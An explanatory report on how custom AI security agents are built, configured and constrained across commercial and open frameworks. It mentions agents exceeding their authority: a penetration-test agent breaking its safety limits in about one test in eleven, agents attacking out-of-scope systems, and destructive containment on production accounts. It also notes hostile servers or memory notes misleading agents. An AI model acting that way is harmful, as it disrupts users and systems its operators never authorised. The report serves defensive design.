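# Custom AI agents for cybersecurity: how they are built, what they may do, and how to limit their mistakes

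## What is a security agent, and what does an agent builder provide?

A security agent is a program in which a language model chooses and runs security tools, step by step, towards a goal. The goal might be to find out whether an employee or an intruder made a particular sign-in, to look for flaws in a piece of software, or to test a company's defences by attacking them. An agent builder is a product or programming framework for defining an agent's instructions, model and tools, the events that start it, and the limits on what it may do. Security companies sell finished agents, and some security teams now build their own.

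A security agent differs from a chatbot in the tools it can use. An analyst who asks a chatbot about a suspicious file has to paste in the evidence and act on the answer by hand. A security agent can fetch the evidence from the organisation's own systems, and with the right tools it can also disable an account or cut a computer off from the network. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, advises using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This excludes plenty of the work that security teams would like to hand over.

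### The work of a security operations centre

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems and responds to attacks. Its analysts spend much of their time on alerts, which are notices from detection software that an event has matched a rule. For example, a program known from past attacks may have started on a laptop, or somebody may have signed in from an unusual country. In a process called triage, the analyst works out whether the alert points to a real intrusion, then closes it or passes it to a more experienced colleague. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) notes that the vast majority of alerts need no action. Somebody still has to look at them to find that out, and *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) links the resulting fatigue to staff leaving and real incidents being missed.

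The evidence is stored in several systems. The log store, usually a SIEM (security information and event management) product, gathers records from across the network, applies detection rules to them and makes them searchable. Endpoint protection runs on individual laptops and servers, where it records which programs start and can isolate the machine. The identity system holds the accounts, checks passwords and second factors, and tracks who has a session open. The ticketing system holds the case, including the alert, the evidence and the analyst's conclusion.

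*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes what moving between such systems is like. Two of the researchers worked shifts as analysts in a large university's SOC during a study of about fourteen months. A typical alert concerned a suspicious outside address. They looked up its reputation with a threat intelligence service (a database of addresses and files known from past attacks), searched the log store for the internal address that had contacted it, found out which device held that internal address at the time, and then looked up the device's owner. Each lookup needed the result of the one before, and each system had its own login and search language. They spent most of their time copying values between browser tabs and only a small part of it deciding whether the alert was real.

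Security teams automated some of this work before language models existed. SOAR software (security orchestration, automation and response) runs playbooks, which are fixed sequences of steps that people write in advance for each kind of event. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (ASD's ACSC, 2025) gives quarantining a system, blocking network traffic and revoking credentials as examples of automated responses. It also warns that a poorly configured platform can mistake normal behaviour for an attack and disrupt a service. AI agents carry the same risk of disrupting services that people depend on.

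### The agent loop and the parts of an agent

Every agent runs a loop that repeatedly calls a model and runs the tools it chooses. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and security agents follow the same pattern. The harness, which is the ordinary code around the model, first assembles a text containing the instructions, a list of the available tools and the task. The model then writes either a final answer, which ends the run, or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a particular function with particular inputs. The harness runs the function, adds the result to the end of the text and sends the whole text back to the model.

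A single task can take hundreds of these rounds, but a model can only process a limited amount of text at once (its context window). When the text passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a condensed version. This could harm an investigation, because condensing might drop a detail that looked unimportant in the first log search but matters later.

The model only writes requests for actions, and the application's code carries them out. In *Agentic Frameworks*, a guide for security engineers from the software company Elastic, Ayenson gives the example of a file lookup. The model writes the name of a lookup function and the file's fingerprint, and the application's code makes the call. That code could also refuse the request or hold it until a person approves. Most ways of limiting an agent depend on this separation between requesting an action and executing it.

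A team has to get the instructions and tools right as well as the model. The instructions describe the agent's role, the order in which to check things, when to give up on a line of inquiry and what the report should look like. Analysts in the university SOC kept several versions and switched between them, because some preferred to look up every outside address first and others preferred to start by identifying the computer. Each tool has a name, a description and a list of the inputs it needs. The model uses these to pick a tool, so a vague description can lead to the wrong tool or to a request that fails.

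Within a run, an agent's memory is mostly the text that the harness keeps sending back to the model. Some agents also store notes between runs. Microsoft gives the example of an analyst who tells a phishing agent that emails from a certain domain come from the company's training vendor, and that it should not flag them unless a link leads to malware. The agent applies that note to every later email. This is convenient, but one mistaken or malicious comment could make the agent miss a whole class of attacks. Microsoft therefore lets an administrator edit or delete stored notes and choose who may give the agent feedback.

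The harness also enforces limits on the agent. Banstola and colleagues' harness stops any run that exceeds its time limit and reports it as failed, and other developers cap the number of rounds.

### What an agent builder adds

A team could write all of this by hand. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* notes that many agent designs take only a few lines of code. An agent builder mostly supplies the tedious parts around the loop. Ayenson lists traces for debugging, error handling, checks on the format of the model's output, and ways for one agent to hand a case to another. A builder may also provide triggers, such as a new alert or a set time of day, and a way to give the agent its own identity. In Microsoft's Security Copilot, an administrator sets the identity each agent runs under and the access that comes with it. Commercial products tend to offer these features through browser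 forms, while open frameworks offer them through code.

Connecting an agent to other systems used to take separate work for each pairing of agent and tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that removes much of this work. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a host, the application that contains the agent, which runs a client for each connection to a server. The server is a small program that sits in front of a tool or a data source. The agent can ask the server for a list of its tools, with descriptions and input formats, and then call them. A team that writes one server for its log store can use it with any agent that supports the standard, and can give it to other organisations. Ayenson considers plain functions simpler for a handful of connections that never change.

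### One run: a suspicious sign-in

Suppose a company's security team has built an agent to investigate suspicious sign-ins. The agent has four tools, which let it search the logs, message the employee, end the account's open sessions and disable the account. At 02:14 the identity system raises an alert. Somebody has signed in to a finance employee's account with the right password and second factor, but from a foreign address and on a device the company has never seen. The alert starts the agent, and one run might go as follows.

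| Tool call | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Search logs: this employee's sign-ins over 30 days | All from one city, on two known devices | Reads only |
| Search logs: other accounts that the foreign address has tried | Three failed attempts on a colleague's account | Reads only |
| Search logs: activity since the sign-in | A new mailbox rule forwards any email containing "invoice" to an outside address | Reads only |
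| Message the employee: "Did you just sign in from abroad?" | No reply within ten minutes | Contacts a person, changes no setting |
| End sessions | Two sessions ended | Changes a production system |
| Disable account | Account disabled | Changes a production system |

The run ends with a report in the ticketing system, which is itself a small change, though one that is easy to correct.

A mistake in the log searches wastes some time and computing, and perhaps leads to a wrong conclusion that a person can still catch. Banstola and colleagues let their agent's model call only a fixed set of read-only functions, so a run that goes wrong wastes an investigation but leaves the SOC's systems unchanged.

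Ending the sessions and disabling the account are both containment, meaning defensive actions that cut something off, and both act on a production system, a live system that real users depend on. After the sessions end, the employee can sign in again, but so can an intruder who still has her password and second factor. Disabling the account keeps both of them out until somebody restores it. If she was only travelling, she is now locked out of her work in a foreign country in the middle of the night. The message changes nothing, but it cannot be unsent, and it would warn the intruder if it went to a mailbox the intruder is reading.

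In MCP, a server can mark this distinction by labeling a tool as read-only or destructive. The standard treats an unlabeled tool as potentially destructive. The protocol's maintainers describe these labels as hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A program can use them to decide when to ask for confirmation, but a badly written or malicious server can label a tool read-only even though the tool deletes files.

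Companies already sell agents that reach the last row of the table. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes a product that contains identity threats in Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by itself when its confidence is high. Microsoft was more cautious with the first six agents in Security Copilot, which take only actions that people can undo. The agent for software vulnerabilities, for instance, assembles a group of patches but does not install them.

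### What an agent gains and loses against a playbook

A playbook for the same alert could be a single rule that ends an account's sessions and disables it if it signs in from a new country on an unknown device. The rule would be fast but would treat the intruder and the travelling employee alike. The agent's steps depend on what it finds. If the employee had replied that she was at a conference and the logs had shown no forwarding rule, the agent could have stopped at the fourth step. The agent's author also didn't have to anticipate forwarding rules. Ayenson thinks the case for agents is strongest in this kind of work, such as handling the thousands of minor alerts that software updates and administrators' routine actions set off each day, where a team could never write a rule for every harmless explanation.

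Direct evidence of the gain is limited. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) compared fixed rules with a language model limited to read-only actions and found that the model caught every real threat while the rules caught 75%. But the test used only six synthetic alerts, and the model caught just one more threat than the rules did.

The drawback is that an agent is less predictable than a playbook. An engineer can read a playbook and test each branch, but nobody can list every sequence of calls that the sign-in agent might make. Two runs on the same alert may search for different things and reach different verdicts. Errors can also compound. If the agent misreads the first search and takes a known laptop for an unknown one, every later step starts from that mistake. ASD's ACSC warns that agents may chain tools together in unexpected ways and so turn a small error into a large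 one.

Much of the practical design work is deciding how much freedom to give the model. Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which code fixes the path and the model fills in particular steps, from agents, in which the model directs the process. It recommends the simplest arrangement that will do the job. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* tests a design between the two, in which the model has some freedom to choose actions inside a defined pipeline. Ayenson would use ordinary code instead of language models to parse high-volume logs and match addresses against blocklists, because it is faster and more reliable. For the sign-in agent, a sensible compromise might be to let the model do the searching and have a fixed rule or a person decide whether to disable an account.

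### Investigating, examining code and attacking with permission

The sign-in agent belongs to the group that investigates and responds. Such agents touch the organisation's own records and controls: logs, accounts, computers, tickets.

Agents that examine code look for flaws in a program's source and often run the program to confirm what they find. They can usually work on a copy of the program inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and processes the agent's code can reach. A mistake then tends to result in a false report, or a faulty fix that somebody has to catch before release.

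Some security agents carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. It is hard to limit these agents to reading a system without changing it, because proving a weakness can mean running commands on a live server. The owner's main protection is the scope, which defines the systems the agent may test and the actions it may take. An agent that goes outside the scope may attack a system whose owner never agreed to the test.

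### Why teams build their own

Bought agents already cover a lot of common work, but they often lack local knowledge. In the university SOC, analysts reused at least part of the agent's text in 98 of 108 tickets but kept its verdict in only 72. They chose which alerts to give it, so these figures describe its use more than its accuracy. The agent labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from a single detection rule for a tool that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. That might be alarming on a corporate network, but it is ordinary at a university, where students run their own devices. No system that the agent could search contained that fact, but a team that controls its agent's instructions can add it.

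*Why Security Teams are Becoming Builders of Agentic AI, not just Buyers* (Pettit, 2026) gives control as another reason to build, because teams that build can set strict lists of permitted tools and put approval steps where they want them. Building can also protect privacy. Banstola and colleagues ran their models on a machine inside the SOC so that names and internal addresses never left the university's network. Some environments are also unusual enough to justify a large custom project. InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* describes a multi-agent system in the core of a big telecom operator's 5G network, with a reported 40% cut in the average times to detect and respond to threats.

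Most of the demand is probably for simpler work than that. Mitchell (2026), in *Intezer launches custom AI agents for security teams*, reports that the security company Intezer found that more than a third of customers' conversations with its AI chat were repeated requests for the same routine work. Intezer responded with a feature that lets customers turn those requests into agents.

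## What can a security team build without writing code?

A security team can now build a working agent by filling in a form or describing the job in a few sentences. The builder handles the programming, but the team still has to choose the agent's tools and decide what triggers it, and can make mistakes in either choice.

Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for security teams, is a good agent builder to examine because Microsoft publishes the format of the file that defines every custom agent.

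### Four ways to make a Security Copilot agent

The easiest way to build an agent without writing code is to describe it in plain language. Microsoft's *Build Security Copilot agents using natural language prompts (Preview)* explains the steps. The user types a description, answers some follow-up questions and gets a draft with suggested tools and instructions. The draft then opens in a form, where the user finishes it. Microsoft still labels this method a private preview, although it is available worldwide.

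A user can also start from a blank form, as Microsoft's *Build an agent from scratch using the agent builder* describes. The form has fields for the agent's purpose, its instructions, the inputs it needs (such as an account name), its tools and its schedule. The user picks tools from a searchable catalogue or creates new ones. A chat panel beside the form can also fill in the fields.

The form's "Permissions" section has a misleading name. It sets how many copies of the agent can exist in an organisation and lists the plugins (bundles of related tools) the agent needs. The agent's tools and the identity it runs under determine what it can do to other systems.

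People who prefer a text editor can write the file themselves and upload it. Developers can also ask the AI assistant in a code editor such as Visual Studio Code to build the agent through Microsoft's MCP tools. In the example in Microsoft's *Quickstart*, the user requests an agent that writes post-incident reports. The assistant calls one tool to create the agent and another to fetch an evaluation of it, and the user has to allow each call. The assistant can then show the file, revise it and deploy it. A developer who has edited the file by hand must add the new version to the chat before asking for deployment. Otherwise the assistant will presumably deploy the version it already had.

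### What the manifest contains

All four methods produce a manifest, a structured text file (usually in a format called YAML) that defines the agent. Microsoft's *Agent Manifest* divides it into three parts. `Descriptor` names the package, `SkillGroups` lists the tools, which Microsoft also calls skills, and `AgentDefinitions` specifies how to install and start the agent. If a team uploads a manifest without `AgentDefinitions`, Security Copilot adds the tools but doesn't create an agent.

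Each group of tools has a format. A KQL tool searches logs using Microsoft's Kusto Query Language. A GPT tool sends a prepared prompt to a language model, an API tool calls a web service, and a LogicApp tool starts a workflow in Azure Logic Apps, Microsoft's automation service. The agent itself counts as a tool in the AGENT format, with its own instructions and a list of the other tools it calls, so one agent can use another.

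A trigger often runs a "fetch" tool at a set interval to get a list of items, such as new alerts, and then starts the agent once for each item. The fetch step is easy to get wrong. Microsoft's *Sample agent YAML* defines an agent that looks up where in the world a web address is hosted. Every five minutes, its fetch tool returns the ten web addresses that employees clicked most recently. If there were fewer than ten clicks in that time, the agent would look up some earlier ones again, and if there were more than ten, it would miss some. The sample has a setting for how many minutes to look back, but the search doesn't use it. This hardly matters in a demonstration, but an agent meant to catch intruders would leave some activity unchecked.

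The sign-in agent from the previous section might look like this in simplified form:

```yaml
# ILLUSTRATION ONLY: simplified, will not deploy as it stands
Descriptor:
  Name: Example.SignIns
  Description: Tools for investigating suspicious sign-ins

SkillGroups:
- Format: AGENT
  Skills:
  - Name: InvestigateSignIn
    Inputs:
    - Name: Account
      Description: The account that signed in
      Required: true
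    Settings:
      Instructions: |
        Compare the new sign-in to {{Account}} with its last 30 days.
        Ask the employee whether they made it.
        End the account's sessions only if the evidence
        points to an intruder. Report what you found and did.
    ChildSkills:
    - SearchSignIns
    - MessageEmployee
    - EndSessions
- Format: KQL
  Skills:
  - Name: ListNewAlerts     # sign-in alerts from the last 5 minutes
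  - Name: SearchSignIns     # one account's sign-ins over 30 days
- Format: LogicApp
  Skills:
  - Name: MessageEmployee   # starts a messaging workflow
  - Name: EndSessions       # starts a workflow that ends sessions

AgentDefinitions:
- Name: SignInAgent
  Triggers:
  - Name: Default
    DefaultPeriodSeconds: 300
    FetchSkill: Example.SignIns.ListNewAlerts
    ProcessSkill: Example.SignIns.InvestigateSignIn
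```

This version of the agent cannot disable an account, because the list under `ChildSkills` contains no tool for it. The sentence about ending sessions is a much weaker safeguard because it is only an instruction to the model, which may misread the evidence and end the sessions of an employee who is merely travelling. No field in Microsoft's reference makes a tool wait for a person's approval, so a team that wants an approval step would have to add it elsewhere, such as in the workflow that ends the sessions.

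"No code" is also a slight exaggeration, because the comments beside the two search tools are placeholders for real KQL queries. Security Copilot can draft those queries, but someone who cannot read them cannot easily check that they search the right records.

### Testing and publishing

In Security Copilot, developers publish an agent before testing it. Microsoft runs automatic checks on the published agent, and if it passes, it appears in the customer's list. The developer can make it visible to "Myself only" or to everyone in the workspace, the shared environment where users and agents work. Contributors can publish agents for themselves, but only owners can publish to the whole workspace.

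The developer then opens the Test tab, enters a sample input and runs the agent. An activity map shows the steps of the run. The developer can also describe the output the agent should produce, and an optional feature called autotune will score the current instructions against that description and suggest better ones. Microsoft's testing instructions don't include a way to simulate actions, so testing the sign-in agent on a colleague's account would probably end the colleague's sessions.

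Publishing a new version under the same name overwrites the old one. A team that might want to go back to an earlier version should keep a copy of each manifest, which it can download from the form.

Once the agent is in the workspace, someone has to set it up with an identity before analysts can run it. Microsoft calls each deployed copy an instance and gives it separate credentials and memory, so feedback from an analyst in one subsidiary does not change how other subsidiaries' copies behave.

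### CrowdStrike's Charlotte AI AgentWorks

CrowdStrike sells a no-code agent builder called Charlotte AI AgentWorks inside its Falcon platform. According to CrowdStrike's *Build your AI security workforce*, the user describes the agent's mission, chooses a model, sets the structure of the inputs and outputs, and selects the actions the agent may take.

AgentWorks gives customers more choice of model than Security Copilot does. They can use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA, or bring their own contract with OpenAI or Anthropic. In Security Copilot, GPT tools must use gpt-4.1. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* (2026) reports that Microsoft's own vulnerability scanner uses GPT-5.4, a much newer model, for its hardest tasks. A team with a choice can use a fast, cheap model for simple jobs and an expensive one for difficult investigations. But models may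 respond differently to the same instructions, so a team that switches should rerun its tests.

AgentWorks also lets teams attach knowledge files. CrowdStrike's *How AI-leading Security Teams Are Building the Agentic SOC* lists playbooks, standard procedures and notes about the customer's environment. A university could use such notes to give its agent the local facts that Banstola and colleagues' agent lacked.

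Agents can run as steps in CrowdStrike's SOAR product, where the customer chooses which steps need approval. Systems outside Falcon can also call these agents. ExtraHop, a network security company, has built an agent that periodically searches for suspicious remote desktop activity and opens a case when the activity crosses a severity threshold.

An audit log records every run, and CrowdStrike says that analysts can trace an agent's decisions back to the source data. Customers can cap an agent's spending, which is useful because a confused agent can repeat its loop many times, adding model charges at each step. Customers can also compare versions of an agent on a fixed set of cases before releasing one. CrowdStrike claims that this makes every version measurably better than the last, but that can only be true for the cases in the set.

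CrowdStrike's customers have built agents for varied work. The consulting firm Kroll uses one to translate detection rules from other vendors' log stores into CrowdStrike's query language. A manufacturer's agents hunt for intruders in industrial control systems and write repair scripts. A German municipality built one that writes rules for suppressing vulnerability findings and calculates when each rule should expire. The municipality's agent can do harm even though it only does paperwork, because a wrong suppression rule hides a real weakness until the rule expires. CrowdStrike itself names an agent that suppresses the wrong alert as a new risk.

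The company's claims about speed deserve some scepticism. Its marketing quotes an unnamed analyst who built the same agent in four minutes with AgentWorks and in six to eight hours with "Microsoft Copilot". This is one person's experience, and the quote leaves out how well either agent worked.

### Torq and Intezer

Torq and Intezer, which sell SOC automation, both added builders this year that differ in how much the customer has to specify. Torq's Agentic Builder does most of the design itself, according to *Torq Introduces New Agentic Builder for SOC Workflows* (Smith, 2026). *Introducing Custom Agents* (Intezer, 2026) describes a builder in which the customer chooses each part. The table compares them with the two larger products, using the vendors' own descriptions.

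| Builder | What the customer sets | Where the agent can act | Trial before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Copilot | Instructions, inputs, tools, schedule | Microsoft's security products, and web services or workflows the customer connects | Test run after a first, private publication |
| AgentWorks | Mission, model, knowledge files, actions, spending cap | The Falcon platform, and outside tools through connectors | Comparison of versions on fixed cases |
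| Torq Agentic Builder | The desired outcome, in plain language, then refinements | Systems across the company that Torq integrates with | Test on real-world data, with previews of emails and case notes |
| Intezer Custom Agents | Instructions, trigger, permitted tools | Intezer's cases, staff email, and connected log, endpoint and identity tools | Dry Run, which simulates every action that would change something |

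Torq's builder plans the agent from the customer's earlier workflows, selects its tools and integrations, and defines its guardrails. That could help a small team that has never written guardrails, but somebody still has to check them. After launch, Torq's main agent, Socrates, monitors the new agent and adjusts it as conditions change. Smith does not say whether a person approves those adjustments. If nobody does, the agent in use could gradually become different from the one the team tested.

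Intezer's Custom Agents have a narrower job. The company's standard product already investigates alerts, and the agents mostly handle the routine work around those investigations. Early customers have built agents that write incident reports, list overdue cases, prepare handovers between shifts and route cases to the right subsidiary. An agent can start on a schedule, on demand, or when something happens, such as a case closing. Intezer restricts some actions in the product itself. For example, an agent can only email active members of the customer's organisation, even if its instructions say otherwise or the model makes a mistake.

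Some of this routine work is still risky. One of Intezer's example instructions is for an agent to review open cases every morning and close the clear false positives. Closing a case doesn't change any production system, but if the case was a real intrusion, the analysts stop looking and the intruder gains time.

Dry Run lets a team see which cases the agent would have closed. It works less well for an agent whose later steps depend on its earlier actions. If a sign-in agent simulated ending a session and then searched the logs, it might find the session still active and do something it would not do in a real run.

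### From single agents to coordinated teams

Vendors have also begun to sell teams of agents that pass work to each other. In May 2026 Google released AI Threat Defense, a platform that uses red, blue and green agents from the cloud security company Wiz, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats*. The names "red" and "blue" come from an older security convention, in which a red team attacks an organisation to test it and a blue team defends it. Green agents fix what the others find.

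Microsoft announced its own version, Project Perception, in July. Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* describes it as a stack of layers. Sensors in Microsoft's products collect signals, and a "context" layer organises them into a picture of the customer's accounts, devices and risks, so agents don't have to piece this together from raw logs each time. A harness assigns tasks to agents and picks a model for each task. "Actuators" then carry out decisions in other Microsoft products. The research firm Forrester thought the coordination was the new part. Its *Microsoft’s Project Perception Announcement And How To Implement It Right* points out that Wiz already had agents in all three colours and ways for users to coordinate them, whereas Microsoft's agents work together to get from finding a problem to fixing it.

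Customers start the agents by choosing a playbook or describing a goal in chat. These playbooks differ from SOAR playbooks because they coordinate agents that choose many of their own steps. Certain events can also start the triage and investigation agents before an analyst opens the alert.

Perception became generally available in November 2026, but parts of it are still in preview. *Microsoft Perception è ora generalmente disponibile* (Spcnet.it, 2026), an article on an Italian technology blog, gives the status of each agent.

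| Agent | Team | Task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recon | Red | Maps the systems and weaknesses an attacker could reach | Available |
| Web App Pen Test | Red | Attacks web applications that the customer has authorised it to test | Preview |
| Alert Triage | Blue | Reaches a verdict on alerts and explains it | Available |
| Attack Investigation | Blue | Reconstructs an attack and recommends a response | Available |
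| Threat Intelligence | Blue | Turns published reports about attackers into structured findings | Available |
| Detection Authoring | Blue | Drafts detection rules and tries them on the customer's past data | Available |
| Posture Prioritization | Green | Ranks weaknesses by urgency | Available |
| Risk Reduction | Green | Proposes web firewall changes and coordinates patching | Preview |

Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*, confirms that Microsoft has released the Recon Agent and the four blue agents. He adds that integrations and "vulnerability shielding" are still in preview, as is MDASH, Microsoft's agent system for finding flaws in source code. Another preview feature, Dynamic Agent Risk, rates the AI agents running in a customer's organisation, including coding agents from other companies, by their exposure, behaviour and potential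 damage.

The agents that Microsoft has released mostly read, rank and recommend. The agent that attacks applications and the one that prepares fixes are both still in preview. This order is sensible because a wrong ranking is much easier to correct than a bad firewall rule.

At first, Perception was available only in Microsoft Defender, the company's threat protection product. The agents for triage, investigation and detection rules can now also use data from some other vendors. Customers pay for what they use and can set a budget.

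### What the vendors leave out

Vendors publish many figures about their agents, but few measure mistakes. Microsoft (2026) announced that its Triage Agent can now handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue. According to Spcnet.it, the figure comes from Microsoft's analysis of about 8 million real alerts. It measures coverage, and an agent could reach a verdict on 80% of alerts but get many of them wrong. Intezer states that it investigates every alert and escalates fewer than 2% to people, but this doesn't measure accuracy either, because an agent that closed every alert as harmless would escalate none.

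The product pages for Perception, AgentWorks and Custom Agents don't give the two error rates a security team would want, which are how often the agent dismisses real attacks and how often it calls harmless events attacks. Microsoft publishes a 96% score on the CyberGym benchmark, but that score is for MDASH. The benchmark counts inputs that make a program crash, so it doesn't measure whether a triage agent can recognise a stolen password.

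There is one exception. Spcnet.it reports Microsoft's results for the Web App Pen Test Agent on the Incalmo benchmark. The agent completed 31.0% of tasks on average, against 15.2% for OpenAI's Codex, and stayed within its safety limits in 91% of the tests that imposed them. Microsoft deserves credit for publishing this, and the agent is still in preview, but a company paying for a penetration test would not accept a human tester who broke the limits in about one test in eleven.

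The vendors are also vague about how much authority the agents have to change settings. Microsoft said in its July announcement that green agents take "corrective actions", but in the questions and answers on its current product page it says they recommend actions. The United Nations University (UNU) describes them as "proposing or executing" changes. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft’s Latest Security Play*, noted in July that officials gave no specifics about how the actuators would work. The Risk Reduction Agent's authority is clearer, since Spcnet.it reports that the customer's IT team keeps final control of deployment.

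Microsoft promises to ask for approval before "critical" or "high-impact" actions, but the product page does not list those actions. Defender uses the same action to isolate an ordinary laptop, which is a nuisance, and to isolate the server that runs a hospital's patient records, which could be a disaster. CrowdStrike leaves customers to decide what each agent may do and where a person must approve. TechRepublic expected that Perception's customers would have to make much the same decisions.

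These gaps are more serious when agents coordinate, because they build on each other's conclusions. Forrester warns of cascading failures in such systems. For example, if the triage agent mistakes a travelling employee for an intruder, the investigation agent starts from a "confirmed" threat and recommends containing the account. The person asked to approve the containment sees two agents in agreement, although the second may only have repeated the first one's mistake.

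## How are security agents built in code?

A team that writes its own harness decides what each agent sees, so it can keep a second agent from repeating the first one's mistake. It also chooses the order of the tasks, the tools for each task, what to store between runs, how to check the results and when to stop spending money. The harnesses that companies have described in most detail are for finding flaws in source code, but a team building an agent to handle alerts faces the same choices.

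A harness can be quite small. *The vulnerability detection agent* (Yan, 2026) describes one built in Python around Anthropic's Claude to examine a 45-line program with three planted memory errors. An agent first drafts a threat model, which describes who might attack the program, how they could reach it and what damage they could do. The program's owner then answers questions that the code cannot settle, such as whether a stranger could supply the input file. Later steps search for flaws, rank them and write a report. The harness gives each agent its own list of tools. For example, the agent that writes the threat model can read and edit files but cannot run commands. The first draft of the threat model already named all three errors, so the program is too easy to show how well the agent works.

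A larger program needs more bookkeeping. This sketch splits the code into areas and sends an agent to search each one:

```python
# ILLUSTRATION ONLY
areas_left = 40                                # cost limit for this run

for area in split(code, threat_model):         # task order
    if database.is_done(area):                 # stored state
        continue
    if areas_left == 0:
        break
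    areas_left -= 1

    for finding in finder.run(area, tools=[read, search, sandbox]):
        if not file_exists(finding.path):      # check by plain code
            continue
        if verifier.disproves(finding.proof, code):   # check by another agent
            continue
        database.save(finding)
    database.mark_done(area)
```

The model controls only what happens inside `finder.run` and `verifier.disproves`. If the run crashes, the next run skips the finished areas. If the model names a file that doesn't exist, one line of plain code discards the finding, so the team doesn't pay for a second agent to check it.

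### Letting agents pass work to each other

CAI (Cybersecurity AI) is an open framework from the Spanish company Alias Robotics for building agents that attack or defend computer systems. It leaves the order of the work largely to the agents. Its seven main parts are agents, tools, handoffs, patterns, turns, tracing and a human in the loop.

Suppose a team has permission to test a customer portal on a practice server. It first chooses a pattern, which is an arrangement of agents with rules for sharing the work. In a hierarchy, a lead agent assigns tasks, while in a swarm any agent can pass the task to another. The team chooses a swarm of three agents, one to map the server, one to attack web pages and one to write the report. Each agent has its own instructions and tools.

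The mapping agent uses one of its tools, a network scanner, and finds a login page. It has no tools for testing web pages, so it makes a handoff, a tool call that transfers the task to the web agent. The web agent tries various inputs until one lets it into an account without a password, then hands the task to the agent that writes the report. This can all happen in a single turn, which lasts until the active agent judges there is nothing more to do. Tracing records the model requests and tool calls, so the team can see afterwards which input worked. A person can interrupt the agents and give them new instructions.

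This freedom suits a penetration test, where the next step depends on the results of the last one, but makes it hard to tell what the agents never tried. A person who can interrupt a run has less control than one who must approve each action, because a harmful command may finish before anybody reacts. The agents also read whatever the target server sends them, so a hostile server can mislead them.

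*CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale from 0 to 5 to separate automation from autonomy. It places tools that suggest steps but leave the decision to a person at levels 2 to 4, and CAI's autonomous system at levels 4 to 5. Teams can also use CAI for single agents that carry out one defined task. The framework works with more than 300 models, and users can add their own tools. It is free for research, but commercial users need a licence.

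### Fixing the steps in a file

Taskflow Agent, from GitHub Security Lab, gives the model much less control over the order of tasks. A taskflow is a YAML file that lists tasks, and the framework runs them one by one. GitHub's *Community-powered security with AI* explains the format with a short demonstration that starts from a security advisory (a public notice about a known flaw) and looks for similar flaws in the same file.

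Each task names a "personality" (instructions for a role), some "toolboxes" (each starts an MCP server) and a prompt. The first task in the demonstration clears a small store of notes. The next reads the advisory, identifies the source file that caused the flaw and saves a summary. Its prompt includes an instruction not to examine the code yet. The last task reads the summary, fetches part of the file and searches it for the same kind of mistake.

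Every task begins with a fresh context, so the last task's only information about the advisory is the saved summary. This makes debugging easier, because a researcher can rerun one task with the same input, but it also makes errors in the summary hard to catch later. If the second task names the wrong file, the last task will audit that file, and it has no tool for rereading the advisory.

Small changes to a prompt can greatly affect cost. In an earlier version of the last task, the model tried to analyse the whole source file at once and used too many tokens, the fragments of text that providers count to measure and charge for model use. GitHub fixed this by telling the model to fetch a small portion of the file. A toolbox can also require the user to confirm a potentially destructive action, as the demonstration does before clearing its notes.

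The main attraction of this design is that people can share what they know. A researcher who has learned to find a certain kind of flaw can write the method as a taskflow and publish it as a Python package, and others can use its toolboxes in their own taskflows. GitHub offers this as an alternative to closed products whose methods outsiders can't inspect. A team should still read a stranger's package before running it, because it can contain executable code as well as instructions.

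### From threat model to patch

Anthropic has published a reference harness called Defending Code that covers every stage from describing the threats to fixing the flaws. *Using LLMs to secure source code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes these stages. Teams can run them interactively through saved instructions in the coding agent Claude Code, or adapt a demonstration harness that scans without supervision.

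The harness drafts the threat model from the code, its change history and past flaws, and then interviews someone who knows the system. In Anthropic's experience, false alarms most often occur because the model lacks information about which inputs the owner trusts. For example, it may report that a corrupted settings file can crash a service, even though only administrators can edit that file. One team's findings were reproducible, but its false positive rate was 40% because the developers did not consider the bugs threats to their project.

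Next, the harness builds the target, the program it will attack, in an isolated container from a recipe that fixes the exact version of the source code. The version must be fixed so that the agent tests the right code. Another team's agent downloaded an old version of a library and reported a flaw in it, but the company was running a different version.

To find flaws, a first pass divides the program into parts, and parallel agents each search one. Without this division, the agents tend to find the same shallow bugs. If it can, an agent also builds a proof of concept, an input or script that triggers the flaw. Anthropic recommends telling these agents what matters and why, and letting them choose the method, because long checklists led to fewer novel findings.

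Verification is a separate step because agents that had to find and verify flaws at the same time left out real ones. The discovery agents report even unlikely flaws, and a different agent, the verifier, tries to disprove each one. The verifier starts in a fresh container with the code and either the proof of concept or the written finding, but without the discovery agent's reasoning, which it might simply agree with. It is told to assume that the finding is false and look for a reason, such as an earlier check that blocks the dangerous input.

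Across the teams Anthropic worked with, adding this sceptical agent roughly halved the share of findings that an attacker could not exploit. When the agent also had to build its own working proof, false positives fell almost to zero. This is Anthropic's summary of its partners' experience, not a controlled comparison, but the effect is large enough that the separate step seems well worth adding. Requiring a proof will also exclude some real flaws, because the agent can fail to prove a flaw that exists.

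Triage merges duplicates and ranks what remains. Plain code first groups findings of the same type that lie within ten lines of each other in the same file, and a model then looks for shared causes among the rest. Before it assigns a severity, the model has to write down whether an attacker needs to log in, what number of other conditions the attack requires, and who would be affected. This makes it less likely to label every flaw of a well-known type "critical".

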